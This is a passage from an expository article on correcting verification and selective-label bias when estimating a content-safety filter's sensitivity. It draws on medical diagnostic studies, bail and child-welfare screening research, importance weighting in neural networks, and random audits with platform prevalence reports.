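With 200 patients, making no correction seems to work best only because two errors happen to roughly cancel. Arifin and Yusof discarded any dataset in which one of the four combinations of test result and disease was empty. A sample of 200 has about 20 sick patients, and the test misses about 2 of them. Since doctors check only 40% of negatives, nearly half of such samples would contain no missed patient who had been checked. Discarding those samples leaves the ones with unusually many misses, which by itself would lower the corrected sensitivity to about 83%, almost exactly what the first two methods gave. Without correction, verification bias raises the sensitivity and roughly offsets this error.

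This rule does not explain why imputation did so much worse than the other two methods. Imputation also fell 3.2 points short when the true sensitivity was 60%, while the others were almost exact. Arifin and Yusof call the result unexpected and want further study. The cause may be how imputation handles uncertainty about a rare event. Suppose the best estimate is that 0.4% of unflagged conversations are harmful, but the estimate could be wrong by a factor of three either way. Draws of 0.13%, 0.4% and 1.2% average 0.58%, so the completed datasets contain too many missed cases and the sensitivity comes out too low. Harmful conversations are usually much rarer than one in ten, so a safety team that uses imputation should compare its result with that of a simpler method.

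### Two old medical datasets

Arifin and Yusof also applied the methods to two datasets that statisticians often use for this purpose. One, from 1972, covers liver scans of 650 patients, 344 of whom had a pathologist's examination of the liver. The other, from 1984, covers 900 patients tested with diaphanography, which looks for breast cancer by shining light through the breast. Only 88 of them had a biopsy.

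| Method | Liver scan: sensitivity | Liver scan: specificity | Diaphanography: sensitivity (95% interval) | Diaphanography: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.79 (0.65 to 0.93) | 0.80 |
| Begg and Greenes | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.29 (0.13 to 0.45) | 0.97 |
| Inverse probability weighting | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.29 (0.18 to 0.55) | 0.97 |
| Multiple imputation | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.28 (0.12 to 0.44) | 0.97 |

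Correction changes the liver scan's figures only moderately, but it lowers the estimated share of cancers that diaphanography finds from more than half to less than half. The size of this drop is very uncertain. The first two methods both give a corrected estimate of 0.29, but with upper limits of 0.45 and 0.55.

Nobody knows the true sensitivity in either dataset, because hundreds of patients never had the reference test. The close agreement between the corrected figures is only weak evidence that they are right, because all three methods assume that labels are missing at random given the test result. If a doctor sent women for biopsy because she had felt a lump, all three estimates would be wrong in the same direction and by about the same amount.

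### When the corrected figures agree and are probably wrong

A French study of another breast cancer test shows how this can happen. In fine needle aspiration, a doctor draws a few cells from a lump with a thin needle, and a specialist examines them under a microscope. El Chamieh, Vielh and Chevret (2022), in *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, studied 1,820 breast tumours from one cancer centre, with histology (the examination of a piece of tissue) as the reference test. Without correction, the needle test's estimated sensitivity was 97%. Begg and Greenes's method lowered the estimate to 86%, and multiple imputation lowered it to 87%.

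The correction depends on the 771 tumours with a negative needle test. Of these, 139 had histology, which found cancer in 24, or 17%. Begg and Greenes's method applies the same rate to the other 632, giving an estimated 109 more cancers. But doctors followed up 472 of those 632 with breast imaging for 18 months and found one cancer, rather than the roughly 80 expected at a rate of 17%.

Follow-up is a weaker test than histology, but the difference is far too small to explain the gap. El Chamieh and colleagues assumed in another part of their analysis that follow-up was right about 85% of the time, and even if it had detected only half of the cancers, it should have found about 40. More likely, doctors ordered histology after a negative needle test mainly when an image or a physical examination worried them. The imputation model included the imaging score, the patient's age and the tumour's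 size, but the researchers did not have the clinical findings. The uncorrected 97% may therefore be closer to the truth than either corrected figure.

One of Alonzo's examples raises similar doubt. Doctors at a hospital emergency department gave 487 patients with chest pain a stress echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart under strain. Begg and Greenes's method lowered the estimate of the scan's sensitivity from 74% to 24%. Only 28 of the 407 patients with a normal scan went on to angiography, and 15 of them had coronary disease. The correction assumes more than half of the other 379 had it too. But doctors rarely order an invasive test after a normal scan, so they probably had some other reason to worry about those 28.

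A safety team can look for the same warning sign. Suppose staff sometimes open unflagged conversations that seem odd, and 10% of these turn out to be harmful. Applying that rate to 94,450 unflagged conversations would give about 9,400 missed cases instead of 400. The company in the example avoids this error because a computer picks its 1% sample. It should leave any conversations that staff opened on a hunch out of the calculation.

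### Prostate screening as a harder test

A better way to judge a correction is to compare it with data from people who were offered the reference test regardless of their first result. Screening for prostate cancer allows an approximate comparison. The first test measures prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein in the blood, in nanograms per millilitre. The reference test is a biopsy, which doctors traditionally recommended when PSA was above about 4.

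In 2003, Punglia and colleagues corrected the results of a screening programme in St. Louis, as Karr (2003) describes in *Lowdown on PSA levels*. Of 6,691 men, 705 had a biopsy because their PSA was above 2.6, a rectal examination was suspicious, or both. The researchers used these biopsies to fit a model that predicted cancer risk from variables such as age, race, family history and the examination result, then estimated how many of the other men would have had a positive biopsy. They acknowledged that unmeasured factors might have influenced both who had a biopsy and who had cancer.

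The Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial followed healthy men for seven years and then recommended a biopsy to every man not yet diagnosed with cancer. *Operating characteristics of prostate-specific antigen in men with an initial PSA level* (Ankerst, Chi and colleagues, 2005) analysed 8,575 men from the trial's placebo group. Of these, 5,587 had at least one biopsy, of whom 1,225 had cancer.

The table compares the trial's results with the corrected ones, including figures that PBS (2003) reported for a lower threshold. The trial did not report results at 2.6, so the table gives the range between the trial's results at 3.1 and 2.1.

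| | St. Louis, corrected | Prevention Trial |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers with PSA of 4.1 or more | 18% under age 60, 35% from 60 | 20.5% |
| Healthy men with PSA of 4.1 or more | 2% under age 60 | 6.2% |
| Cancers above a threshold of 2.6 | 36% under age 60 | 32% to 53% |
| Healthy men above a threshold of 2.6 | 6% under age 60 | 13% to 28% |
| AUC | 0.86 under age 60 | 0.70 under age 70, 0.68 overall |

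The sensitivities from the two sources agree fairly well, and both show that the traditional threshold misses most cancers, which nobody could have learned from the biopsied men alone. This agreement is a success for the correction, because the trial's results came out two years after it.

The AUCs are much further apart, and Cronin and Vickers give a good reason to doubt the higher one. An AUC depends on the whole range of scores, including low PSA levels, at which hardly any man in St. Louis had a biopsy. They infer from the published figures that there were no known cancers among men under 60 with a PSA below 0.9, and calculate that a single known cancer in that group would have reduced the corrected AUC from 0.86 to 0.78. Using data from the Prevention Trial, they estimate that well over 100 of the group's roughly 2,300 men had cancer. In the trial, 17% of the cancers were in men with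 a PSA below 1.1.

The two populations also differed in ways that could account for part of the gap. The trial admitted only men aged 55 or over with a normal rectal examination and a PSA of 3.0 or less. This excluded the men whose cancers the test would most easily have caught, so it probably lowered both the sensitivity and the AUC. Men under 60 less often have the benign enlargement that raises PSA in healthy men, which would help explain why the St. Louis group had fewer false alarms. About a third of the men in the trial had no biopsy, so verification bias may also affect its figures.

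The results also depend on how the disease is defined. The trial's AUC was 0.68 for any cancer but 0.83 for the most abnormal-looking ones. Another correction, in *Sojourn-time-corrected receiver operating characteristic curve (ROC) for prostate specific antigen (PSA) test*, estimates the missed cases from cancers that appeared between one screening and the next. It lowered the sensitivity at a threshold of 4 from 86% to 55%, still far above the trial's 20.5%. Many of the cancers that a biopsy finds in a healthy man would not have caused symptoms before his next screening, so this method counts far fewer cancers as missed.

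For a filter that scores conversations, the comparison suggests that correction is most trustworthy near the threshold, where reviewers have read some conversations on both sides. A corrected AUC also depends on conversations with very low scores. If reviewers almost never read those, the company should report sensitivity at the thresholds it might use instead of the AUC.

### Correcting a trained model

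So far the aim has been to measure a filter that already exists. A company may also want to train a new classifier on the reviewed conversations, and it can use the same weights to do so. Training normally minimises the total loss, a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are. The weighted version minimises

Σ (V × loss / π)

which on average equals the loss over all traffic, if labels are missing at random and overlap holds. Machine-learning researchers call these importance weights.

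Weights are sometimes unnecessary. If reviewers chose conversations based only on content that the classifier also sees, then the reviewed conversations of each kind already contain the right share of harmful ones. This is why the crude classifier trained only on reviewed conversations learned the correct shares for open and ambiguous requests. With enough data, a model flexible enough to learn the right answer for every kind of conversation will do so with or without weights. A simpler model can't avoid some errors, and weights help it by making errors on common kinds of conversation count for more.

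Weights also help when the choice of which examples to record depended on something that the company logged but does not show to the classifier. Suppose 1,000 conversations ask about locks. Of the 100 that come from accounts with earlier violations, 50 are harmful. Of the other 900, 10 are harmful. Reviewers read all of the first group and a random tenth of the second, so they see 190 conversations, 51 of them harmful. A classifier that sees only the text would learn that 27% of questions about locks are harmful. With a weight of 1 for the first group and 10 for the second, it would learn the correct rate of 6%.

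Large neural networks may not respond to the weights in this way. Byrd and Lipton reported in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2019) that weights influenced networks early in training, but this effect faded as training continued. A large network can often fit every training example. Once it does, the loss on each example is so close to zero that even multiplying it by a hundred makes little difference.

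The mathematics makes this more precise. Let m be the margin, the amount by which the model's score favours the correct label. With the usual loss function, the loss on an example the model gets clearly right is about e^(−m). A weight of 100 changes this to

100 × e^(−m) = e^(−(m − 4.6))

since the natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6. The weight therefore has the same effect as requiring 4.6 extra units of margin. That is a lot when typical margins are 1 or 2, but very little after long training has raised them to 50.

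Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, and batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, restored some of the effect of weighting. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. Both of the techniques that helped are common. The weights specify how much each conversation should count but not how much regularisation is needed to achieve that, which leaves a company with an awkward choice.

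Later research partly disagrees about how serious the problem is. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2022), by Ke Alexander Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, attributes the problem to the loss function, not the size of the network. If the loss falls more slowly, for example as 1/m², where m is the margin, a weight of 100 is equivalent to requiring ten times the margin, and that requirement does not fade as margins grow. In their experiments, models trained with such a weighted loss were up to 9 percentage points more accurate than models trained with the usual one. Zhai, Dan and colleagues were more pessimistic in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2023). They proved that, under their assumptions, a broad class of reweighting methods produces large models close to those trained without weights. Regularisation did not help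 if it was too weak to affect how well the model fits its training data.

These results mostly concern networks trained until they fit their data. A company that adapts a language model with one or two passes through its examples may stop while the example weights still affect the model. Byrd and Lipton's finding about early training makes this plausible, but it does not show how large the effect would be for conversations weighted by their chance of review.

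Copying cases instead of weighting them has the same problem. Arifin and Yusof propose rebuilding a full-sized dataset by drawing at random from the verified cases, with probabilities proportional to 1/π. The advantage they give is that an analyst can then use any ordinary method on the result. This works well for measuring sensitivity. But if the company rebuilt its 100,000 conversations this way, the 400 or so unflagged harmful ones would be copies of the same 4, each repeated about 100 times. A large network could memorise those 4 and learn little about the other 396 or so in the original data.

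The weights remain useful after training, whatever effect they had during it. A company can set aside part of its reviewed sample, run the finished classifier on it, and calculate weighted results for each possible threshold. It can also correct the scores. If the classifier gives questions about locks a 27% chance of harm, the weighted sample will show that only about 6% of them are harmful, and the company can lower the score to match. The network learns nothing new from this adjustment, so the classifier gets no better at telling a burglar's question from a locksmith's.

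## Corrections when the reasons for recording are hidden

All the methods in the previous section fail if reviewers choose what to read based on something related to harm that the log does not contain. Suppose the company stops using a computer to pick its 1% sample and instead lets reviewers open unflagged conversations on a hunch. Their hunches are fairly good, so they open 10% of the harmful unflagged conversations and 1% of the harmless ones, which comes to 40 harmful conversations and about 940 harmless ones.

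An analyst can see from the log only that reviewers opened about 980 of 94,450 unflagged conversations, or 1.04%. If the analyst gives each of these a weight of 1/0.0104, or about 96, they will estimate that the filter missed about 3,850 harmful conversations, when it actually missed 400. They will then estimate the filter's sensitivity at about 13% instead of 60%. Without any correction, the estimate would have been 94%, so weighting replaces an overestimate with a larger underestimate.

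The analyst could not detect the error from the log, because the company would have the same log if about 3,850 unflagged conversations were harmful and reviewers had opened 1.04% of them at random. If reviewers opened more conversations on the same kind of hunch, the estimate would be more precise but still wrong.

### Worst-case bounds

One response is to assume nothing about the unread conversations and calculate the range of possible results. In the original example, reviewers read about 945 unflagged conversations and found 4 harmful ones, which left 93,505 unread. If none of the unread conversations is harmful, the filter caught 600 of 604 harmful conversations, a sensitivity of 99.3%. If all of them are harmful, it caught 600 of 94,109, or 0.6%.

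Reading more conversations helps little. If reviewers read half of the unflagged conversations and found 200 harmful ones, the range would still be 1.2% to 75%, because harm is so rare that the unread conversations far outnumber the harmful ones the filter caught. An assumption is needed to rule out the possibility that 93,505 conversations about recipes and homework are all harmful, even though nobody believes it.

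Worst-case reasoning can still show that some filters are better than others. Suppose a new filter makes the same decisions as the old one, except that it no longer flags 2,000 conversations that reviewers read and found harmless. The new filter is better whatever the unread conversations contain, because both filters make the same decisions about them.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* proves a related result for algorithms that make yes-or-no decisions about two groups of people. It measures accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by how similar the two groups' rates of "yes" decisions are. The recorded labels sometimes show that an existing algorithm is not among the best available compromises between accuracy and fairness. In that case, the paper constructs a single replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less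 fair, whatever the missing labels are.

### How strong a hidden reason would have to be

A less extreme approach is to limit how different the unread conversations can be, and to see how the result changes with the limit. Statisticians call this a sensitivity analysis, though it has nothing to do with a filter's sensitivity. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, set out a general version. In one form of it, the analyst chooses the lowest and highest plausible values of a multiplier, Γ, in

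P(Y = 1 | X, V = 0) = Γ × P(Y = 1 | X, V = 1)

Here Γ is the rate of harm among unread conversations divided by the rate among read ones that look the same in the log. If Γ is 1, the hidden reason makes no difference and ordinary weighting works. When reviewers follow hunches, 4.1% of the unflagged conversations they open are harmful, and the estimates are:

| Γ | Estimated missed harmful conversations | Estimated sensitivity |
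|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,850 | 13% |
| 1/2 | 1,950 | 24% |
| 1/5 | 800 | 43% |
| 1/10 | 420 | 59% |
| 1/20 | 230 | 72% |

The true value of Γ is slightly below 1/10. An analyst who assumed only that Γ lies between 1/20 and 1 would report a sensitivity between 13% and 72%, a wide range that includes the true sensitivity. If the analyst instead assumed that Γ lies between 1/2 and 1, the reported range would be 13% to 24%, which is too low.

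The same calculation can test a particular conclusion. Suppose the company plans to replace its filter because the filter seems to miss more than half of all harmful conversations. That conclusion holds only if Γ is above about 1/7, which Rambachan and colleagues would call the breakdown level. Hunches could easily make the opened conversations seven times as likely to be harmful as the rest, so the company should not rely on the conclusion.

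Rambachan and colleagues used this approach on personal loan applications to a large Australian bank. In an analysis that ignored hidden reasons, a credit score appeared more accurate for applicants with higher incomes. They calculated how strong the hidden reasons would have to be for that difference to disappear, so that other researchers could judge whether hidden reasons that strong were plausible.

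Their framework can also use a proxy, a second outcome available for everyone. For example, a lender might know whether a rejected mortgage applicant later defaulted on a credit card. The analyst assumes the proxy agrees with the true outcome equally often in accepted and rejected cases.

This assumption can easily fail when harm is rare. Suppose the company runs a slower model on all its unflagged conversations, and this model catches half of the harmful ones and wrongly marks 0.1% of the harmless ones. Its labels will match the reviewers' on 97.9% of the conversations they opened, but will be correct on 99.7% of those they didn't open, because fewer of those are harmful. An analyst who assumes 97.9% for both groups will calculate a sensitivity between 21% and 25%, when the true value is 60%.

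### Bail and child-welfare screening

Much of the research on hidden reasons concerns court decisions. An American judge decides whether a defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail, and only a released defendant can fail to return to court. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses bail as an example of selective labels. The judge may have noticed things the dataset does not record, such as the defendant's manner or a supportive family in the courtroom. If judges release people with long criminal records only when something else reassures them, a model trained on released defendants will underestimate the risk from other defendants with similar records.

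The child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County has the same problem. Its dataset has more than 800 variables about the families, including criminal history and use of public services, but not what the caller said, which call workers rely on heavily when they decide whether to investigate. A call worker's suspicion makes the outcome possible to observe, as a moderator's does, whereas a judge's suspicion prevents the outcome from appearing.

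### Lenient and strict judges

Some judges release defendants whom others would detain. Lakkaraju and colleagues use these differences in a method called contraction. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each hear 100 similar cases. The lenient judge releases 90 defendants and the strict judge releases 70, of whom 12 fail to return to court. To test a model against the strict judge, a researcher has it rank the lenient judge's 90 released defendants by risk and removes the 20 it ranks riskiest. The researcher doesn't have to guess any outcomes, because the lenient judge released all 90. If only 8 of the remaining 70 failed to return, the model did better than the strict judge.

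Contraction cannot test the model at a release rate above 90%, the lenient judge's own rate. It also credits the model with the lenient judge's 10 detentions, which the model might not have made. This has little effect when the lenient judge releases nearly everyone, but can seriously distort the results in moderation.

Suppose the company divides its unflagged conversations randomly between two reviewers, giving each 47,225, of which 200 are harmful. A sparing reviewer opens 10% of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones, about 490 in all, and finds 20 harmful. A keen reviewer has the same hunches but acts on them three times as often, opening about 1,470 and finding 60 harmful. To test a model against the sparing reviewer, the company would have it choose 490 of the keen reviewer's 1,470 conversations. But the keen reviewer's hunches have already raised the share of harmful conversations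 in that set, so even a random choice would contain about 20, and a model that can't tell harmful conversations from harmless ones would do as well as an experienced reviewer.

The comparison is fair only if the decision-makers have similar caseloads, and the surest way to make caseloads similar is to assign cases at random. The economist Emily Leslie cites a 1932 study of New Jersey judges who were randomly assigned defendants. The most severe judge imprisoned 57.7% of convicted defendants and the most lenient 33.6%. Because the assignment was random, a gap this large probably reflects differences between the judges rather than between their cases.

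Differences between judges can also help estimate the risk among all defendants, including those in jail. A judge who released everyone would reveal that risk directly. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) used the nearly random assignment of judges in New York City to estimate average risk by race. Since no judge releases everyone, they had to extend the trend across real judges to an imaginary one who would. A moderation team would have to extend it much further, from reviewers who open 1% or 3% of conversations to one who opens them all. In the example, the harmful share is 4.1% for both reviewers, so the trend is flat and extending it gives the same wrong estimate of 3,850 missed conversations.

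### What several reviewers can and cannot reveal

Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, work out what can be proved from data in which several decision-makers determine which labels are recorded. They treat the assignment of a decision-maker as an instrumental variable, meaning that it affects whether a label is recorded but is unrelated to the label itself. For reviewers who choose which conversations to open, this requires that they open conversations at different rates, that their assignment is unrelated to harm given the logged features, and that their assignment affects the recorded label only through the decision to open.

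Even if all this is true, it does not determine how much harm there is. An exact answer needs a further condition on how reviewers use hidden information. If that condition holds, then for two reviewers the harmful share equals

(difference in the share found harmful) / (difference in the share opened)

The calculation uses only the additional conversations that the keen reviewer opens, so it works if they are representative of the whole. The example shows what happens when they are and when they are not:

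| Reviewer | Opened | Found harmful | Estimated harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparing | 490 | 20 | – |
| Keen, acting on the same hunches three times as often | 1,471 | 60 | 4.1% |
| Keen, opening an additional 2% of harmful and harmless conversations alike | 1,435 | 24 | 0.42% |

Only the last row gives the true share. Chen and colleagues prove that the formula is correct exactly when their extra condition holds. The condition holds if every decision-maker uses the hidden information in the same way and differs from the others only by adding or subtracting a fixed amount, as in the last row. It also holds if everything needed to predict the label is in the log, or if the hidden influences on the decision are independent of the hidden influences on the label. They think the condition is often implausible in practice.

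Even when the condition holds, the estimate can be far off by chance. In the last row, the keen reviewer finds only four more harmful conversations than the sparing one, and the difference between two such counts commonly varies by six or seven, so the estimated harmful share could easily be several times too high, or even negative.

Without the extra condition, the data only narrow the true share of positive cases to a range. For each decision-maker, the true share is at least the share that person found and at most that share plus the share left unlabelled. A researcher can take the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit across all decision-makers. Chen and colleagues prove that the resulting range is tight, meaning that the data cannot rule out any value inside it.

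This works reasonably well for bail. If 18 of the 90 defendants the lenient judge releases fail to return, then between 18% and 28% of all 100 would fail to return if released. For the company's unflagged conversations, the range is 0.13% to 97%, because even the keen reviewer leaves 97% of them unopened.

The lower limit is still somewhat useful. The keen reviewer found 60 harmful conversations in a random half of the unflagged traffic, so all the unflagged traffic should contain at least about 120, although the two reviewers together found only 80. The filter's sensitivity is therefore at most about 83%.

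Chen and colleagues also use these ranges to train classifiers, choosing the one with the lowest worst-case error. They tested the method on 10,459 approved home loan applications with known repayment outcomes. They simulated 10 loan officers, assigned the applications to them at random and hid the outcomes of the applications these officers rejected. The officers' decisions depended partly on a variable that was related to repayment but unavailable to the classifiers.

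Inverse probability weighting did about as well as no correction. The new methods' advantage grew as the hidden variable became more influential. The method based on ranges did better than the exact formula even when the formula's condition held, perhaps because the formula divides one uncertain estimate by another. The loan officers were simulated, so the results do not show that real ones differ from each other in ways that would help these methods.

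### When experts agree

Comparing reviewers cannot help if none of them ever opens a certain kind of conversation. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggested in 2018 that the reviewers' agreement could serve as a label. They train a model to predict whether a call worker will order an investigation. If the predicted chance is below 5%, they assume that the workers are right to reject the case and label it negative. For investigated cases, they use the observed outcomes as labels.

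On the hotline's real data, this made no difference to overall performance, probably because the model could predict few rejections confidently. It helped on a partly simulated version of the data, where confident rejections were correct by design. In that version, a model trained only on investigated cases made errors that did not show up when the researchers tested it only on investigated cases.

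One worker handles each call, and different shifts receive different calls, so what looks like agreement among workers may come from only one person. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by calculating how much each prediction would change if one worker's past decisions counted slightly more. The method accepts agreement as a label only if the prediction does not depend on one or a few workers.

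They tested this on emergency patients' vital signs, with 20 simulated experts deciding who needed priority. A model trained to predict hospitalisation identified the patients who needed priority with an AUC of only 0.796, because some of them were not hospitalised. Adding labels based on the experts' agreement raised the AUC to about 0.86, even when the experts made many mistakes on the cases where they were less consistent. Every patient in these main tests had a recorded outcome, so the gain came from improving on a poor outcome measure, not from filling in missing labels.

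The researchers then made the experts biased against women:

| Simulated bias | AUC, outcomes only | AUC with experts' agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Half the experts reject all women | 0.795 | 0.816 |
| All experts reject 80% of the women who need priority | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| One expert sees 95% of the women and rejects them all | 0.795 | 0.801 |
| All experts reject all women | 0.795 | 0.602 |

The method worked when bias was inconsistent or confined to some experts, but when all of them shared an absolute bias, the model learned it. Nobody can tell from the data alone whether experts agree because they are right or because they share a mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest checking whether the new labels change how often the model selects people from different groups. When all the experts shared the absolute bias, the gap between women and men shifted by 59 percentage points. It also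 shifted by 10 to 21 points in the other three cases, where overall accuracy did not suffer, so a shift is a reason to investigate but does not prove bias.

On 46,544 real hotline calls, the method gave higher ranks to cases in which a social worker later confirmed the allegations or offered the family services. It predicted whether the child would be removed from home about as well as a model trained on that outcome alone. These results cover only investigated calls, so they do not show whether the workers were right about the calls they rejected.

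Moderation has an additional problem, because reviewers may know nothing about a conversation they do not open, whereas a call worker who rejects a case has at least heard the call. In the earlier retraining example, reviewers never saw the 800 requests disguised as worry about a neighbour. This method would treat the lack of review as perfect agreement and label all 800 harmless, although 200 were harmful.

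The 5% cut-off is also far too high for rare harm. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that if a decision is almost certain from the logged data, hidden information cannot influence it much. But reviewers following hunches open only about 1% of unflagged conversations, and they are ten times as likely to open a harmful one as a harmless one. Unless the logged features show that some conversations are much more likely to be opened, the method would label all unflagged traffic harmless.

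### What a moderation team would need

| Method | What the team would need |
|---|---|
| Worst-case bounds | Counts of read and unread conversations, flagged and unflagged |
| Sensitivity analysis | A defensible limit on how much read and unread conversations differ |
| Proxy outcome | A second signal for every conversation that is equally reliable for read and unread ones |
| Comparing reviewers | Random assignment, large differences in how much reviewers open, and a log of what each one could have opened |
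| Experts' agreement | Several experts who saw enough to judge, and a reason to trust their shared opinion |

Comparing reviewers would probably require the largest changes to everyday work. A tool may record who opened a conversation but not who saw its title and moved on, and the team needs both to calculate how often each reviewer opens the conversations they see. Reviewers also work different shifts and speak different languages, so a computer would have to assign conversations at random among people who share a shift and a language, and the team would compare reviewers only within those groups. The comparison fails if reviewers pick their own cases from a shared queue.

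The person who opens a conversation should not be the only one to label it, because a reviewer who opens many conversations may also be quicker to call them harmful. Assignment would then affect the label directly, which breaks one of the conditions Chen and colleagues set. A second reader who does not know who opened the conversation can prevent this.

These studies tested their methods on court, loan, insurance, medical and child-welfare data, not on flagged conversations with chatbots. D'Amour (2025), a researcher at Google DeepMind, comes closer to AI safety in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, which discusses how selective labels complicate the evaluation of AI systems meant to support or replace human decisions. But the methods he describes, by Ben-Michael and colleagues, were also demonstrated in a real-world criminal justice setting.

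## Random audits and other changes to what is recorded

A company whose reviewers open conversations on a hunch can't tell from its log how many harmful ones they left unopened. A random audit is one change to data collection that avoids this problem. A computer selects conversations at random and records each one's probability of selection, and reviewers read every conversation selected. QUEXTA avoided workup bias by giving all its patients an angiogram, and an audit similarly reviews every conversation in a small sample.

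Nobody has to guess the reviewers' reasons, because the reviewers no longer choose. The draw depends only on what the company told the computer to use, so labels are missing at random by design. The estimated amount of harm in the traffic is the weighted total

Σ (V × Y / π)

where π is the logged recording probability. If a harmful conversation has a 1% chance of selection, it adds 100 to the total when the computer draws it and nothing otherwise. On average it adds 0.01 × 100, or 1, which is correct. The same holds for every harmful conversation, as long as its probability is above zero and the reviewer recognises the harm.

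Random audits also work only if reviewers read every conversation the computer selected. If they skip languages they don't speak, or users delete some conversations before anyone opens them, the unread conversations may differ from the rest, and hidden reasons may again affect which conversations are recorded.

### Four harmful conversations in 945

Random selection introduces sampling error. In the running example, reviewers expect to find 4 harmful conversations among the 945 unflagged ones they read. The estimate of 400 missed conversations is right on average, but a different sample could easily contain 2 or 7. If reviewers find 4, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number runs from 1.1 to 10.2. The filter may therefore have missed from about 110 to 1,020 harmful conversations, which corresponds to a sensitivity from 85% down to 37%.

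When reviewers followed hunches, they found 40 harmful conversations, and the estimate of missed harm was 3,850. An analyst who treated the reviewers' choices as random would have calculated an interval of about 2,750 to 5,250. This interval is much narrower relative to the estimate, but the true number, 400, is far below it.

Majumdar and colleagues' random sample of 1,000 Bluesky posts serves as a small audit. It contained 27 unsafe posts, of which the platform's moderation service had flagged at most 6, or 22%. With so few unsafe posts, the 95% interval extends up to about 42%, but that is still low enough to show that the service missed more than half of the unsafe posts.

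Halving the error takes about four times as many reviews. If the company repeated its audit on 12 similar sets of traffic and found 48 harmful conversations in all, the interval for the average number missed would narrow to about 295–530. Sensitivity would then be between 53% and 67%, assuming that neither the filter nor the traffic had changed.

### Reading more at middling scores

The company can also learn more from the same number of reviews. Suppose the filter gives each conversation a score. Of the unflagged conversations, 9,450 have middling scores, and 360 of them are harmful. The other 85,000 have low scores, with 40 of them harmful. The table compares three ways to allocate 945 reviews. The standard deviation is the typical size of the sampling error.

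| Reviews | Middling scores read | Low scores read | Average estimate of missed harm | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rate for both groups | 1% | 1% | 400 | 199 |
| Half on each group | 5% | 0.56% | 400 | 118 |
| All on middling scores | 10% | 0% | 360 | 57 |

If the reviews are split evenly, about 95% of estimates should fall within roughly 230 of the truth, instead of 390. To do as well with a simple random sample, reviewers would have to read about 2,600 conversations.

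A single audit of this kind still provides little information about the low-scoring conversations. Reviewers will usually find no harmful ones among the 470 or so they check, but that result is compatible with as many as 540 among the 85,000. The company would need several audits to rule out a problem of that size.

Reviewing only conversations with middling scores gives the smallest sampling error but the wrong estimate. Low-scoring conversations can't enter the sample, so the estimate would still be about 360 if 4,000 of them were harmful. This design therefore can't find the filter's most confident mistakes, which have low scores.

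Pinterest runs a daily audit that draws more heavily on suspicious content, which Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. The chance of drawing an item is proportional to

views × (risk score + a small constant)

The constant gives every item viewed that day some chance of selection. New items without a score get the day's median score. Over a year of use, this raised the share of violating items in the sample to 6 to 11 times the share from sampling by views alone. The risk score is never used as a label, and the estimate divides by each item's probability of selection, so a poor score makes the estimate less precise without biasing it. In a simulation where the score became much less accurate, the interval widened by 63%, but the bias stayed below 0.3% of the true value.

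Relying too heavily on the score can widen the interval. In another simulation, using the score narrowed the interval by 46%, and using its square narrowed it a little more, but using its fourth power made it 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. With the fourth power, a violating item with a low score has a tiny chance of selection, and if the computer does draw it, its huge weight distorts the estimate.

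### Published figures for rare harms

Pinterest's audit measures prevalence as the share of views that went to violating content. Facebook (2019) described a similar method, in which a post seen a million times is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post seen once. Most chatbot conversations have only one reader, so a chatbot company could count conversations instead of views.

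Facebook (2021) explained why it preferred prevalence to its older measure, the share of removed hate speech that its systems had found before anyone reported it. That share had risen from 23.6% to over 97%, but Facebook acknowledged that the measure "doesn't tell us what we are missing". According to Engadget's *Meta's latest transparency report details bullying on Facebook and Instagram*, leaked documents showed that Facebook's researchers thought it could act on only 3 to 5% of hate speech. Facebook disputed such claims, but the two figures are compatible. If a platform has 100,000 hateful posts and removes 4,000, of which its systems found 3,900 before anyone reported them, the older measure is 97.5% even though the platform removed only 4% of the hateful posts.

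Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives these recent changes in prevalence:

| Content | Late 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity and sexual activity, Facebook | 0.10–0.11% | 0.07–0.08% |
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 0.15–0.16% | 0.20–0.21% |
| Violent and graphic content, Instagram | 0.09–0.10% | 0.14–0.15% |

Meta credits the fall to language models that closed gaps in enforcement, and attributes the rises to real-world events. Changes this small can also come from changes in labelling. Meta said in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that nudity on Instagram had appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% because it had changed its reviewers' training and workflows. This apparent rise is about as large as the fall on Facebook. Meta also said that its next reports would use AI to help measure prevalence, so some of the changes in the table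 may reflect a new labelling method.

Prevalence measures how much harm got through, but not what share the filter stopped. If people post half as much harmful content, prevalence will fall by half even if the filter hasn't improved. Meta also reports that about 91% of its enforcement on Facebook is correct. According to Meta's *precision metric*, that figure comes from samples of content the company had already acted on, so it doesn't measure what the company missed.

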